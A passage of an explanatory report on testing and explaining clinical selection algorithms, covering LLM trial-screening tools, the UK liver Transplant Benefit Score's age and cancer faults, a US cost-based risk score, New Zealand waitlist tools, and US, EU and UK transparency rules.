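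A genuine quotation can still mislead. When Unlu and colleagues tried shorter passages, the system sometimes concluded that a patient was still taking ambrisentan, a drug for high blood pressure in the lungs, after the patient had stopped. A reviewer who looked up the prescription would have found it where the system indicated, and would have caught the error only by also looking for a later note.

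In other cases the evidence is real but the medical conclusion is wrong. Two of the three patients wrongly listed in Texas had Lewy body disease, which the system misclassified as Alzheimer's-related psychosis. The two conditions can look alike, so an accurate quotation about hallucinations and memory loss might well have reassured a non-specialist reviewer.

"Unknown" is the hardest judgement to check because there is nothing to quote. It may mean that nobody recorded where the 78-year-old woman lives, or that the search missed the right passage in 120 notes. A display could help by showing the closest passage the search found, such as "daughter drove her to clinic", and how many notes it covered.

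### Did the stated reason produce the judgement?

Jin and colleagues call TrialGPT's explanations "faithful", but the physicians checked only whether the explanations were correct, not whether GPT-4 had based its labels on them. GPT-4 writes each explanation before the label, so the explanation can influence the label, but the label may still depend on something the explanation leaves out.

One way to find out is to change the notes and run the model again, as with a counterfactual explanation. For the woman of 78, a tester could try the following:

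- Delete the sentence about her discharge. The judgement on admission should change from "met" to "unknown".
- Move the discharge back two years. The judgement should change to "not met".
- Change her recorded ethnicity. Nothing should change.

If deleting the sentence about the admission does not change the model's decision, the stated reason may still be true, because another note may mention the same admission. The tester would have to remove every mention before concluding that the model was relying on something else. Passing all three tests would not prove that the reason was complete, because there is always another detail to vary.

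Chaturvedi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind on a clinical task in *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing*. They had Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, predict from hospital notes which patients would soon be diagnosed with type 2 diabetes, with and without a line giving the patient's age, race, ethnicity and gender. In one hospital's records, the model flagged Black patients 9 percentage points more often than other patients with the line, and 1 percentage point more often without it. The line therefore changed the predictions for some patients, and a written reason that mentioned only their weight and blood pressure would have been incomplete, even if it looked sensible.

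Race is associated with diabetes risk in the US, so using it is not automatically a mistake, but the model described that association unreliably. Given only a patient's race, ethnicity or gender, it sometimes wrote that diabetes is more common among White Americans than other groups, and sometimes that it is more common among Black and Hispanic Americans, which official figures support. It also sometimes wrote that women are at lower risk than men, and sometimes the opposite. This suggests the model was producing whatever general claim suited its answer.

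The number of questions in a prompt also affected RECTIFIER's decisions, though a written reason about the patient would not include it. To save money, Unlu and colleagues put all the exclusion questions into one prompt, which cut the cost from 10 cents per patient to 2. With the same patients and notes, the share of eligible patients that RECTIFIER found fell from 92.3% to 73.7%, and the share of ineligible patients it rejected fell from 93.9% to 77.9%.

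Unlu and colleagues also describe an older woman with obesity whose doctor had written that she did not have heart failure, solely because a blood test was normal. The study staff accepted this. RECTIFIER correctly answered that she did. The test is unreliable in patients with obesity. They write that it is "impossible to determine how GPT-4 arrived at that decision". GPT-4 could have written a reason if asked, and probably a good one, but removing her breathlessness, her swollen legs and her heart measurements from the notes one at a time would have shown more about what the answer depended on.

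Checking the quotation against the notes is usually more useful to a reviewer assessing one patient. If the notes show that the woman was in hospital in March, she meets the criterion however the model reached its answer. The service that runs the list has more need to check what influenced the model's answer, because a model that responds to ethnicity or to how questions are grouped may treat other patients wrongly even when each reason looks sound by itself.

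### A specialist reads the reasons

Chaturvedi and colleagues built a system called REVEAL around the same Llama model. For each patient, the model makes ten predictions, each with a written reason. A smaller model scores how credible they are, and the majority vote among the highest-scoring predictions becomes the answer. Since the answer comes from a vote, none of the ten reasons fully explains it.

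A senior endocrinologist judged a small number of patients from their last two notes, then read REVEAL's explanations and judged them again. The specialist did not change a single judgement. Chaturvedi and colleagues published four of the cases:

| Patient | Specialist's view of the risk | REVEAL's prediction | Diabetes diagnosis recorded later |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | High | High | No |
| B | High | High | Yes |
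| C | Low | High | No |
| D | High | Low | Yes |

They take the result as a sign that the explanations are not unduly persuasive, which would be welcome given the danger of over-reliance. But the four cases barely support that conclusion. The specialist and REVEAL already agreed on patients A and B, and the specialist was right about C and D, so had no reason to change their mind. None of the cases shows whether a good explanation would have corrected a specialist's mistake, and a less experienced doctor might have deferred to REVEAL on C or D.

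The specialist's comments on the explanations are more informative. For patient C, a woman of 40, REVEAL gave six reasons, including asthma and a cough. It cited a slightly raised glucose reading, which measures sugar, under a heading about high blood fats, and the specialist called this inaccurate. Patient D had a BMI of 55.7. REVEAL's explanation mentioned the severe obesity but gave it less weight because the BMI had not risen much since the previous measurement, and relied instead on a normal blood sugar test. The specialist thought that the obesity and the patient's Hispanic ethnicity should have counted for more. The problem was how the explanation weighed the facts about patient D, so checking those facts would not have revealed it.

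The written reasons also came with some loss of accuracy. In the same hospital's records, an even smaller Llama model trained to answer only true or false scored a patient who later developed diabetes higher than one who did not 65% of the time. REVEAL's figure was 58%, although it did at least as well on its yes-or-no answers.

### Choosing between two patients

Written criteria often leave several patients equally eligible, and a service might ask a language model which should come first. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues gave several models hypothetical choices of this kind, asking which patient should receive a donor kidney. They compared the answers with choices people had made in earlier academic studies, according to Fetzer's *Who gets the kidney?* (2026), a university news report on the work.

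The models weighted the patients' attributes very differently than people did. They also rarely expressed indecision, even when they could choose to toss a coin. Further training on a small number of examples often brought the models closer to people in both respects. Agreement with people in a study does not make a choice right, and a transplant service would want to follow its own policy. But the lack of indecision is a problem for anyone who relies on written reasons. If nothing in the records separates two patients, the accurate explanation is that they are tied, yet a model that picks one can always write a reason for doing so. A service could test for this by presenting the same two patients in the opposite order. If the model then picks the other patient, the reason it first gave did not determine its choice.

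## Testing whether the selection rule itself is sound

Checking every entry behind a patient's score and repeating the calculation can miss a rule that ranks a whole group of patients badly. Finding that kind of fault requires running the rule on many patients and comparing the results. Researchers who did this with the score that ranks UK patients for donor livers found that it gave older patients much higher priority than equally ill younger ones. It also predicted that patients with liver cancer would survive longer without a transplant than similar patients who had no cancer.

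### The Transplant Benefit Score

The UK used to share out livers by region and give priority to the sickest patients. Doctors measured severity with UKELD, a simple formula based on a few blood tests. In March 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, introduced a national scheme. When a liver becomes available, a computer now calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for the adults on the main waiting list and ranks them:

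score = predicted survival with this liver − predicted survival without a transplant

The calculation uses seven items about the donor and 21 about the patient, according to Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*. The donor's items include age and body mass index, and the patient's include age and blood test results, according to the charity PSC Support's explanation for patients, *National Liver Offering Scheme introduced*. Because the calculation uses the donor's data, a patient's rank can change from one liver to the next.

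The British Liver Trust, another charity, describes three possible goals for such a scheme. Ranking by need gives livers to the sickest patients, so fewer people die waiting, but some may not live long afterwards. Ranking by utility gives livers to those likely to live longest after a transplant, who are often less ill, and leaves the sickest at greater risk. Ranking by benefit combines the two by looking for the largest gain in survival, but it is the hardest to check. A working group recommended ranking by benefit in November 2014, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's allocation policy. Explaining one patient's score does not test whether that was the right choice.

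### Five years instead of a lifetime

Since the score is meant to measure benefit, one might expect it to favour young people, who have more years to gain. But it counts only survival within the first five years. The developers chose five years because those data were readily available and longer follow-up was not, according to Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*

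Two invented patients show the effect:

| | Woman of 30 | Man of 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 3 years | 1 year |
| Survival with a transplant | 35 years | 12 years |
| Gain over a lifetime | 32 years | 11 years |
| Gain within five years | 5 − 3 = 2 years | 5 − 1 = 4 years |

The man gets the liver, even though the woman would gain almost three times as many years. A case explanation could accurately report her score of two years, and her doctor would find no errors in her record.

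Most groups of patients live for an average of about 4.5 of the first five years after a transplant, according to Narayanan and colleagues. Expected survival after a transplant is therefore nearly the same for everyone, and the ranking depends mostly on how soon patients would die without one. In practice the score measures need, although the main argument for its complexity was that it would also account for survival after the operation.

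A patient group had pointed out the problem in 2015, three years before the scheme began. The group told the health service that the limit "in effect diminishes the benefits for younger patients". It also objected that the score would not account for what a long wait does to a young person's career and family life.

Counting more years would not necessarily put the youngest patients first. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation*, which did not use the UK score, compared people who had transplants with people who did not, and followed them for well over five years. The gain was 4.9 years for patients aged 18 to 29, 6.4 years for those aged 30 to 49, 6.3 years for those aged 50 to 69 and 3.7 years for those aged 70 or over. The youngest patients' gain was limited partly because they also lived longer without a transplant. This method also stops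 counting at a fixed point, though a later one, so it probably still understates what the youngest patients gain. On these figures, a longer period would remove much of the oldest patients' advantage but would hardly separate a patient of 40 from one of 60.

### Comparing equally ill patients of different ages

Narayanan and colleagues cite a 2024 study as confirmation that the score disadvantages younger patients. The researchers took the ages and blood results of patients whom the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh had assessed between December 2002 and November 2023. Of 2,093 patients with chronic liver disease, 1,808 had complete data and were ill enough to join the UK waiting list, which normally requires a UKELD score of at least 49. The researchers combined these records with representative synthetic data, calculated each patient's Transplant Benefit Score and compared two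 age groups:

| Median | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of liver disease (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Each figure is a separate median, so the last row is not exactly the difference between the two rows above it. The age groups also showed no difference in MELD or MELD 3.0, two other severity scores that other countries use to rank patients.

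Nearly all of the gap in the benefit score comes from predicted survival without a transplant, which differs by 598 days. Predicted survival with a transplant differs by only 26 days, in favour of the older group. The five-year limit removes the advantage that younger patients would have had after the operation, so the prediction of survival without a transplant leaves them with a much lower benefit score.

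This other prediction could still be right when severity scores are equal, because UKELD does not use age, and a man of 65 may well die sooner than a woman of 30 with the same blood results. Narayanan and colleagues accept that younger patients are more likely to survive five years without a transplant. However, the difference may be smaller than the score makes it. According to the 2024 study, short follow-up and biases in waiting-list data may have made the predictions less accurate. *The way forward*, which is about organ allocation in general, describes one such bias. Patients often receive a liver because they are in particular danger. They then leave the waiting list, and nobody can observe how long they would have lived without the transplant. Models that ignore this can give inaccurate estimates of the risk of waiting.

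The study also estimated that some older patients could reach a score at which an offer was likely while their UKELD was still below 49, the usual minimum for joining the list, but many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, had told the Financial Times that it was "impossible" for anyone under 45 to score high enough, however ill. The study suggests that this was a slight exaggeration, since a younger patient who was extremely ill could reach that score.

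These results come from one transplant unit and from modelled scores, not actual offers, but waiting times are consistent with them. Before 2018, patients aged 26 to 39 waited 172 days on average, about 40 days longer than patients over 60, according to BBC figures in TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm following longer waits*. The article gives two figures for how much longer younger patients waited under the new scheme, 156 days and more than 200, either of which would be a large increase.

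### A model in which cancer lengthens life

The fault that affected cancer patients was harder to see. Attia and colleagues simulated patients with chronic liver disease, then added liver cancer to the same patients and recalculated the score. Cancer should shorten a patient's expected survival without a transplant, but in the model a small tumour multiplied it by a median of 2.08. Several tumours multiplied it by 2.07, and a large one by 1.49.

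Longer predicted survival without a transplant lowers a patient's score. Suppose a patient is predicted to survive 1,600 days with a transplant and 400 without, for a score of 1,200. If a tumour raises the prediction without a transplant to 800 days and leaves the other unchanged, the score falls to 800, and the patient drops down the list because of the cancer.

Narayanan and colleagues suggest how this could have happened. The developers built separate models for patients with and without cancer, using two sources of data. The cancer patients in those data may have been younger or otherwise healthier, so each model could fit its own patients reasonably well and still give absurd results when compared with the other. Anyone could inspect the weights in these regression models, but none of the weights represented having cancer, because a cancer diagnosis moved the patient from one model to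 the other.

A case explanation would probably have missed the fault for the same reason. A feature attribution from the cancer model would compare a cancer patient with other cancer patients. It might correctly show that the tumour's size lowered the score a little, without revealing that the same patient would have scored higher with no tumour. A counterfactual explanation could have revealed the fault, but only if someone had thought to remove the cancer from the patient's data, which would be an unusual change to test when the diagnosis is correct.

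The effect also appeared in the scheme's results. During its first three years, excluding a pandemic suspension, patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score. They were 58% more likely than patients with chronic liver disease alone to leave the list because they had died or deteriorated. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a 2020 paper for its liver advisers, records the scheme's monitoring committee's concern about the number of offers to liver cancer patients. Counting offers by diagnosis was enough to reveal a possible problem, and the simulation later identified its source.

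NHS Blood and Transplant updated the score's weights in October 2022, four and a half years after the launch. Narayanan and colleagues describe the update as correcting the bias against cancer patients. The update left the five-year limit in place. In May 2023 the organisation set the weight for being a hospital inpatient to zero in the models for patients without cancer, according to its *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*. That item had been statistically significant, but fitting past data well was not enough reason to keep it.

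### The case for the score

The score's defenders first cite its effect on deaths on the waiting list. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* describes a simulation that compared ranking by need, utility and benefit with the old regional system. In the simulation, ranking by benefit reduced deaths on the list and gave the population the most years of life. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) is the developers' own account of the models and simulations.

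Results since the launch are less clear. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the yearly figure has ranged from 6% to 12%, according to the ninety-month review. Survival one year after a transplant did not change significantly. Narayanan and colleagues accept that the scheme has saved lives, but suspect that part of the improvement came from national sharing, which began at the same time and made livers available to very ill patients in regions that had been short of them. The pandemic makes the years even harder to compare.

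The scheme also seems to have corrected an older imbalance. According to the 2024 age study, death rates became equal across age groups after the score moved livers from younger to older patients, and short-term deaths on the waiting list fell. A critic who looks only at the score could miss that some shift towards older patients was reasonable if they had been dying more often under the previous system.

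*UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm* (Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues, 2023) is a direct reply to the letter about cancer. Prasad, a transplant surgeon in Leeds, wrote that transplantation "remains a zero-sum game" in which any adjustment harms one patient to help another. A reader commenting on the essay by Narayanan and colleagues summarises a medical point from the same reply, that young people with cancer tend to have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. The reader adds that MELD, the alternative critics preferred, also has problems with cancer patients.

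Whenever one patient moves up, another loses a liver, as Prasad says, but the total number of years that patients gain depends on who gets each liver. Prasad's argument applies equally to the original mistake, because if the model overestimated how long cancer patients could wait, it was already harming them and helping others without anyone having decided that it should. The medical point is stronger, since it gives a reason for making some cancer patients wait. But it does not show that a tumour lengthens life, and the people running a scheme could write such a delay into its rules if they wanted one.

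### What doctors saw and what a public calculator revealed

Transplant doctors receive a ranked list of patients, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Organ Offering Scheme Algorithms*, a public record of its allocation software. They combine this with other information about the donor and patient to decide whether to accept the liver. If they decline, the offer goes to the next patient. The Financial Times reported in 2023 that doctors cannot override the score to move a patient up.

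Doctors have more freedom with livers from donors who died after their hearts stopped, because these stay outside the national scheme and the nearest transplant centre chooses the recipient. They accounted for about a quarter of liver transplants (1,699 of 6,623) in the scheme's first seven and a half years. PSC Support's *NLOS*, the charity's response to an official review, calls these livers a lifeline for some people with primary sclerosing cholangitis (PSC), a bile duct disease often diagnosed in people in their twenties or thirties.

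The Financial Times investigation, which Narayanan and colleagues recount, centred on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient with cystic fibrosis. She learned of the score by accident. Her liver doctors lacked even basic knowledge of it, and when she asked the health service for an explanation, staff repeatedly told her she would not understand.

Meredith then found a web calculator that Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist, had built with his team. Anyone could enter a patient's details and see the score. A user could change only the age and see how the score changed, without knowing any of the weights. This was how she discovered how strongly the score favoured older patients. Harrison also helped run the cancer simulation, which used much the same method with many invented patients.

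Someone who changes one item for one patient in a calculator learns only about that patient, who might be an unusual case. It takes hundreds of patients to show that a pattern is general.

NHS Blood and Transplant's record lists the risk that its algorithms could seriously harm some patients, and names involving patients and clinicians as the safeguard. This safeguard only partly worked for the five-year limit, because patients identified the problem in 2015 but the limit stayed.

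### What the review of the scheme decided

When a committee reviewed the liver scheme in 2025, patient charities asked it to reconsider the weight given to age, have the calculation peer reviewed and publish the calculation in a form patients could follow, according to PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025).

PSC Support's later response, written in September 2025, describes the recommendations in a draft of the committee's report. The main ones were:

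- Replace the benefit score with one based on need, and include quality of life and clinical factors beyond UKELD.
- Stop using age as an unadjusted item.
- Introduce an appeals process immediately.
- Provide a tool with which people can calculate priority scores.
- Make the system simpler and easier to change.

The draft also proposed standard extra points for patients with certain diagnoses. PSC Support welcomed this because a score based only on the risk of death could still overlook people who live for years with severe symptoms. The committee agreed that the risk of death does not fully measure need, but noted a lack of validated ways to measure these patients' quality of life. The new score may therefore be easier to explain, but agreeing on it may be just as hard.

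Testing a selection rule does patients little good if nobody can change the software afterwards. The call for a more flexible system arose because some changes that the scheme's advisers had agreed had still not been made after more than five years.

Manas (2025) reported in *Medical Director Bulletin* in December that the committee had finished and the work was moving to implementation. Ian Rowe, a co-author of the letter that exposed the cancer problem, is one of the two people leading it.

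### Testing against illness instead of cost

The US algorithm that Obermeyer and his co-authors studied had a different fault in its target. It predicted health care costs instead of illness, so it gave Black patients the same scores as healthier White patients.

The usual test of a prediction is to compare it with what happened. The algorithm did well on this test, because Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. A hospital that used only this test would have concluded that the algorithm treated both groups alike.

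The researchers instead compared the scores with a measure of need that the algorithm did not predict:

1. They grouped patients by score, so that everyone in a group had the same priority.
2. They counted each patient's chronic conditions from the medical records.
3. They compared the counts for Black and White patients within each group.

If the score had measured illness, Black and White patients with the same score would have had about the same number of conditions, but Black patients had more. The researchers also calculated that if sicker Black patients below the cut-off for automatic selection replaced healthier White patients above it, the share of Black patients among those selected would rise from 17.7% to 46.5%.

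Removing race from the data would not have helped, because the algorithm did not use race. Narayanan and colleagues similarly point out that public information about the liver score concentrated on its inputs, although the choice of target often matters more for fairness. In both systems the developers chose a convenient target, health care costs in one and survival over five years in the other, instead of what the service needed to measure.

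The test requires data that the score leaves out, so a hospital that had bought the algorithm and held only scores and bills could not have run the test. Counting chronic conditions is also a rough measure of need, since mild asthma and severe heart failure each count as one. But that roughness alone would not easily explain a large, consistent gap between two groups with the same score.

### New Zealand's equity tools

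Two tools in New Zealand gave patients points and used the total to decide the order in which staff contacted them to book planned operations. The tools made no predictions, so they could not have predicted the wrong outcome. Māori and Pacific patients, people in poor areas and people in remote places tended to wait longer, and the tools were meant to reduce those differences.

Health New Zealand's *Evaluation of two tools used for waitlist prioritisation for planned care* (2024) describes what each one counted:

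| Northern tool | Southern tool |
|---|---|
| Clinical priority category | Urgency |
| Ethnic group | Ethnic group |
| Deprivation of the neighbourhood | Deprivation of the neighbourhood |
| Living inside or outside Auckland | Living in a rural area, or earlier emergency visits |
| Days already waited | |
| Clinical specialty | |

The tools were used after a surgeon had agreed to operate and had put the patient in a priority category. When the patient's points reached a threshold, staff offered a date for surgery. Managers adjusted the threshold according to how many operations the service could do. Clinicians and services could override the order, and they did not have to use the tools.

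Anyone who knows the points in rules like these can work out how many days of waiting each item is worth. Suppose a tool gives one point per day of waiting and 30 points for living in a rural area. A rural patient then moves ahead of an otherwise identical city patient who joined the list less than 30 days earlier. The review made this kind of conversion for the Southern tool. Such conversions let a surgeon or patient judge, for example, whether living far from a hospital should count for as much as a month's wait.

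Knowing how many points patients received did not show whether those points were justified. New Zealand law allows measures that help groups disadvantaged by discrimination, but they must be rational and in proportion to the disadvantage. If rural patients waited ten days longer on average, 30 points would be hard to defend, but if they waited 60 days longer, 30 would seem low. The developers relied on what staff understood about inequities and on the opinions of local analysts and clinicians, rather than on such data. They also did not document how they had built the tools, so the review panel needed meetings and repeated requests before it could describe them fully.

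The deprivation item is easy to understand but can be wrong for an individual patient. The index gives the average for a small area, so a well-off patient in a poor neighbourhood gets points that a poor patient in a wealthy one does not.

The panel also asked whether patients with less urgent conditions were overtaking those with more urgent ones. Staff had set the points so that a patient in a lower clinical category would not outrank one in a higher category who had waited the same number of days. Lower-category groups did sometimes overtake higher ones, and staff reportedly had manual checks to find and correct this. The panel found it difficult to tell how well those checks had worked.

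The panel also could not establish whether the tools had reduced inequities. Hospitals had introduced other measures to shorten waits during and after the pandemic, some waiting times had been improving before the tools arrived, and nobody had planned an evaluation or collected the data for one. Most of the staff it interviewed thought the tools had helped as part of the wider effort.

The panel found no evidence of harm, but this is only weak reassurance because hospitals did not routinely measure harm to people on waiting lists beyond the length of the wait. The same lack of data limits any judgement of the previous system, under which some groups already waited longer.

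The panel concluded that a tool of this kind was legally and ethically justifiable, but that neither tool followed best practice for developing an algorithm. It recommended that developers of any future tool derive the points from data, involve the right experts from the start, publish the method and monitor the results. Both tools were still in use when the panel reported in March 2024, and their use ended later that year.

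## What the law requires clinicians and patients to be told

When Sarah Meredith asked the health service to explain her liver score, staff told her she would not understand. Whether a health service may respond this way depends on the country, the kind of software and who is asking. Most American and European rules on AI and medical software require developers to inform the organisations and clinicians who use it. Patients' rights to be informed come mainly from data protection law.

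| Rule | Who must inform whom | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FDA's fourth criterion (US) | Developer informs clinician, if the software is to escape regulation as a medical device | In force, with new guidance since January 2026 |
| HTI-1 source attributes (US) | Developer of certified record software informs its users | In force until 28 December 2026 |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 (EU) | Developer informs the organisation using the system | Apply from December 2027, or August 2028 for medical devices |
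| AI Act, Article 86 (EU) | Organisation that made the decision informs the patient | Start date unclear |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 (EU) | Organisation responsible for the data informs the patient | In force |
| UK GDPR, as amended in 2025 | Organisation responsible for the data informs the patient | In force, with new rules on automated decisions since February 2026 |
| Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (UK) | Central government bodies inform the public | Compulsory as government policy, not by statute |

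The invented nurse-call list can be a test case for each of these. Every month the software scores patients' records and lists everyone with 8 points or more. One woman has 9 points: 4 for a recent admission, 3 for heart failure and 2 for an assumed BMI. A nurse reviews her listing. A man with a recent admission, heart failure and a normal BMI has 7 points, so he is not on the list and nobody looks at his record.

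### The FDA's fourth criterion

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some software as a medical device in the US. In 2016 Congress exempted clinical decision support software that meets four criteria, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets for developers. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings, it must work with medical information, and it must support a clinician's decision without replacing it. It must also be intended to let the clinician "independently review the basis" for a recommendation instead of relying primarily on it.

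A developer whose software fails the fourth criterion can still sell it as a medical device, but may first have to convince the FDA that it is safe and effective. The developer has to provide an explanation to avoid that process, but has no general duty to explain.

Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the version dated 29 January, sets out what the FDA recommends that developers provide:

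- the software's purpose, and the clinicians and patients it is meant for
- the data it needs, why they are relevant and how good they have to be
- a plain-language account of how the developer built and tested it, including the data used and the results
- the relevant facts about the individual patient, including any data that are missing, corrupted or unexpected

The first three items make up a model explanation, and the last is a case explanation. For the woman on the nurse-call list, the nurse would need to see the admission, the heart failure and the fact that nobody had measured her BMI. The flag that English GPs saw for QCovid would probably not have been enough, because it showed that values had been assumed but not which ones, and it left out the illnesses.

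The recommendations are not binding, and a developer may meet the criterion in another way. But the FDA's examples suggest it takes the criterion seriously. One example describes software that reads a patient's record after a mammogram and suggests follow-up. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites and clearly stated its purpose and intended users. The FDA would still treat it as a device, because the clinician cannot properly see which data it used, whether the training cases resemble the clinician's own patients, or "the key variables that influenced the recommendations".

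In another, even more similar pair of examples, both tools rank treatments using a database of clinical studies, one for cancer and one for depression. The cancer tool qualifies for the exemption because it gives clinicians the full studies and identifies which ones best match the patient. The depression tool does neither, so it is a device. The FDA does not suggest that either ranking is more accurate.

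The guidance does not specify whether a SHAP chart would be enough. Covington, a law firm, points out that the document does not address AI, even though the FDA presented it as being about AI. A chart would show the influential variables but would also have to mark any assumed values.

### Decisions that leave no time for review

The FDA says software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet the fourth criterion, however good its explanation. It reasons that a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to check the basis of a recommendation, and that urgency makes over-reliance worse. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA had put this limit under the third criterion. Covington considers the move technical, with the FDA's overall approach unchanged.

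Whether the FDA regulates predictive software can depend on how far ahead the software predicts. The FDA does not intend to regulate certain software that predicts a patient's future risk of a heart attack or similar event, but it does intend to regulate the same software if it predicts the risk over the next 24 hours. It also does not regulate a tool that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, but it does regulate a tool that uses near real-time measurements to guide an immediate response in hospital.

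A list for monthly phone calls does not seem time-critical. The FDA's examples of regulated devices include software that helps clinicians manage heart failure patients by predicting hospital admission from data such as daily heart rate. The FDA calls that use time-critical but, as Covington notes, has never said what separates time-critical uses from others. A developer who changed the nurse-call list from monthly to daily, to catch patients about to deteriorate, might turn it into a medical device without altering the formula.

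This does little for the man with 7 points, because the criterion concerns the recommendations that software presents, and it presents none about him. Under the guidance, automation bias includes failing to act because no prompt appeared, but the nurse would receive the recommended patient-specific information only for people on the list. The criterion also does not require anyone to tell either patient anything.

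### The end of the American model card

A second American rule, HTI-1, required something closer to a label. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) finalised it in late 2023 to set conditions for certifying the software that holds patients' records. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls the rule's section on decision support the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records.

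From January 2025, developers had to give users 31 "source attributes", together often called a model card, for each predictive tool that came with the software. These attributes covered who built and paid for the tool, its intended use, known risks, training data and performance, and how the developer would monitor it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that users had to be able to reach a plain-language description on the screen, either by clicking through to it or by following a link.

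The nurse could learn from such a card that the tool uses BMI and how well it had predicted admissions in tests, but not that this woman's BMI was assumed, because a model card describes only the tool. The card is more useful to a committee deciding whether to buy the tool. If there had been a card for the algorithm that predicted health care costs, a hospital could have seen that its output was cost but that it was intended for patients with complex health needs, and might have asked why the two differed.

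In December 2025, ONC proposed ending the requirement for the cards, less than a year after it took effect. The final rule, HTI-5, appeared on 28 October 2026 and takes effect on 28 December, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress by GAO, the US government's audit office. The rule removes 14 certification criteria instead of the proposed 34, but it still ends the card requirement. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that developers will no longer have to display the attributes, keep them up to date or manage the tools' risks as a condition of certification.

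ONC mainly argued that hardly anyone read the source attributes. It wrote in the proposal that it knew of no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened or changed one. The California Department of Justice (2026) replied that its own inquiry had found hospitals relying on vendors' assurances that their tools were unbiased, with little insight into how the tools worked. It also cited a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and hospital group, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important. The survey is weak evidence because people can value transparency without ever opening a model card, and the coalition was promoting its own model cards.

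Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) has a better reply, which some of the public comments also made. The cards were mainly for the hospital's purchasing, safety and governance teams, rather than the clinician on a night shift. Those teams could use them to question a vendor before buying a tool and later compare its performance with the vendor's promises. If that is right, counting how often clinicians opened the cards doesn't show whether the cards were useful.

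Hospitals can still demand the same facts in their contracts, though a small hospital may have little bargaining power. Nonalgorithmic also argues that, for tools outside the FDA's device review, only the federal nondiscrimination rule now remains. That rule requires hospitals to look for tools that use characteristics such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. This view may be slightly too pessimistic. A decision support tool is exempt from device review only if it meets the fourth criterion, so its developer still has a reason to provide much of what was on the card. But developers judge for themselves whether their tools qualify, so a hospital may be the first outsider to check.

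### What the EU's AI Act will require

The AI Act, passed in 2024, covers software that infers how to produce its results, but not software that only follows rules written entirely by people. It would probably cover a model that learned its weights from past records, but not a nurse-call score whose points were set by a committee. The simplest lists, such as one built like England's original shielding rules, would therefore not have to meet the Act's requirements, even though their mistakes can be just as harmful.

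The strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. One way to be high-risk is to appear in the Act's Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. Two of its entries matter here:

- systems that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to judge whether people are eligible for essential public services, including health care
- systems that sort emergency calls, set priorities for sending out emergency services or triage patients in emergency care

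The nurse-call list is not emergency triage, but the entry on eligibility may apply if a public health service runs it. The service could argue that every patient is eligible for a call and the software only decides the order. That distinction makes little difference to the man with 7 points, who gets no call either way. An identical list in a private clinic would fall outside the entry unless the clinic was acting for a public authority.

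If the list is high-risk, Article 13 requires the developer to make it transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret the results. The instructions must cover its purpose, accuracy, known risks and required data, as well as how well it performs for particular groups where appropriate. They must also describe any ability the system has to explain its results, but only "where applicable", so the article does not clearly require every system to explain individual cases.

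Article 14 requires the developer to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its results, stay alert to automation bias and override it. A nurse could hardly do this from the number 9 alone, but probably could if the system also showed the three items, with the BMI marked as assumed.

Article 86 gives patients themselves the right to ask the organisation that made a decision based on an Annex III system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect on them that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The man could argue that missing the call put his health at risk. A useful answer would give his score, the cut-off and the part the nurse played, but the article doesn't require that much detail. It also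 applies only where no other EU law already provides the right.

### Why medical devices follow a different path

Software that helps clinicians choose a diagnosis or treatment usually counts as a medical device in the EU, and an outside body must normally assess it before sale. The AI Act separately classifies such software as high-risk. According to the Council of the European Union's text of the amendments, the Act applies "in conjunction with" existing product law, which is meant to let developers meet both sets of rules in one process.

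Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III. If an AI medical device recommends against an operation, the surgeon should eventually get the information that Articles 13 and 14 require, but the patient can use Article 86 only if the device also fits an Annex III entry, as emergency triage software might.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force in July, postponed the requirements for high-risk AI. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The law firm Cooley says the Annex III requirements were delayed mainly because the technical standards that developers need to show compliance were not ready.

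Cooley also lists a deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. In the original Act, that date was for systems already on the market before the requirements began to apply. Although Cooley's wording seems to cover most European patient lists, a public health service that buys a new system in 2028 should probably not count on having until 2030 to comply.

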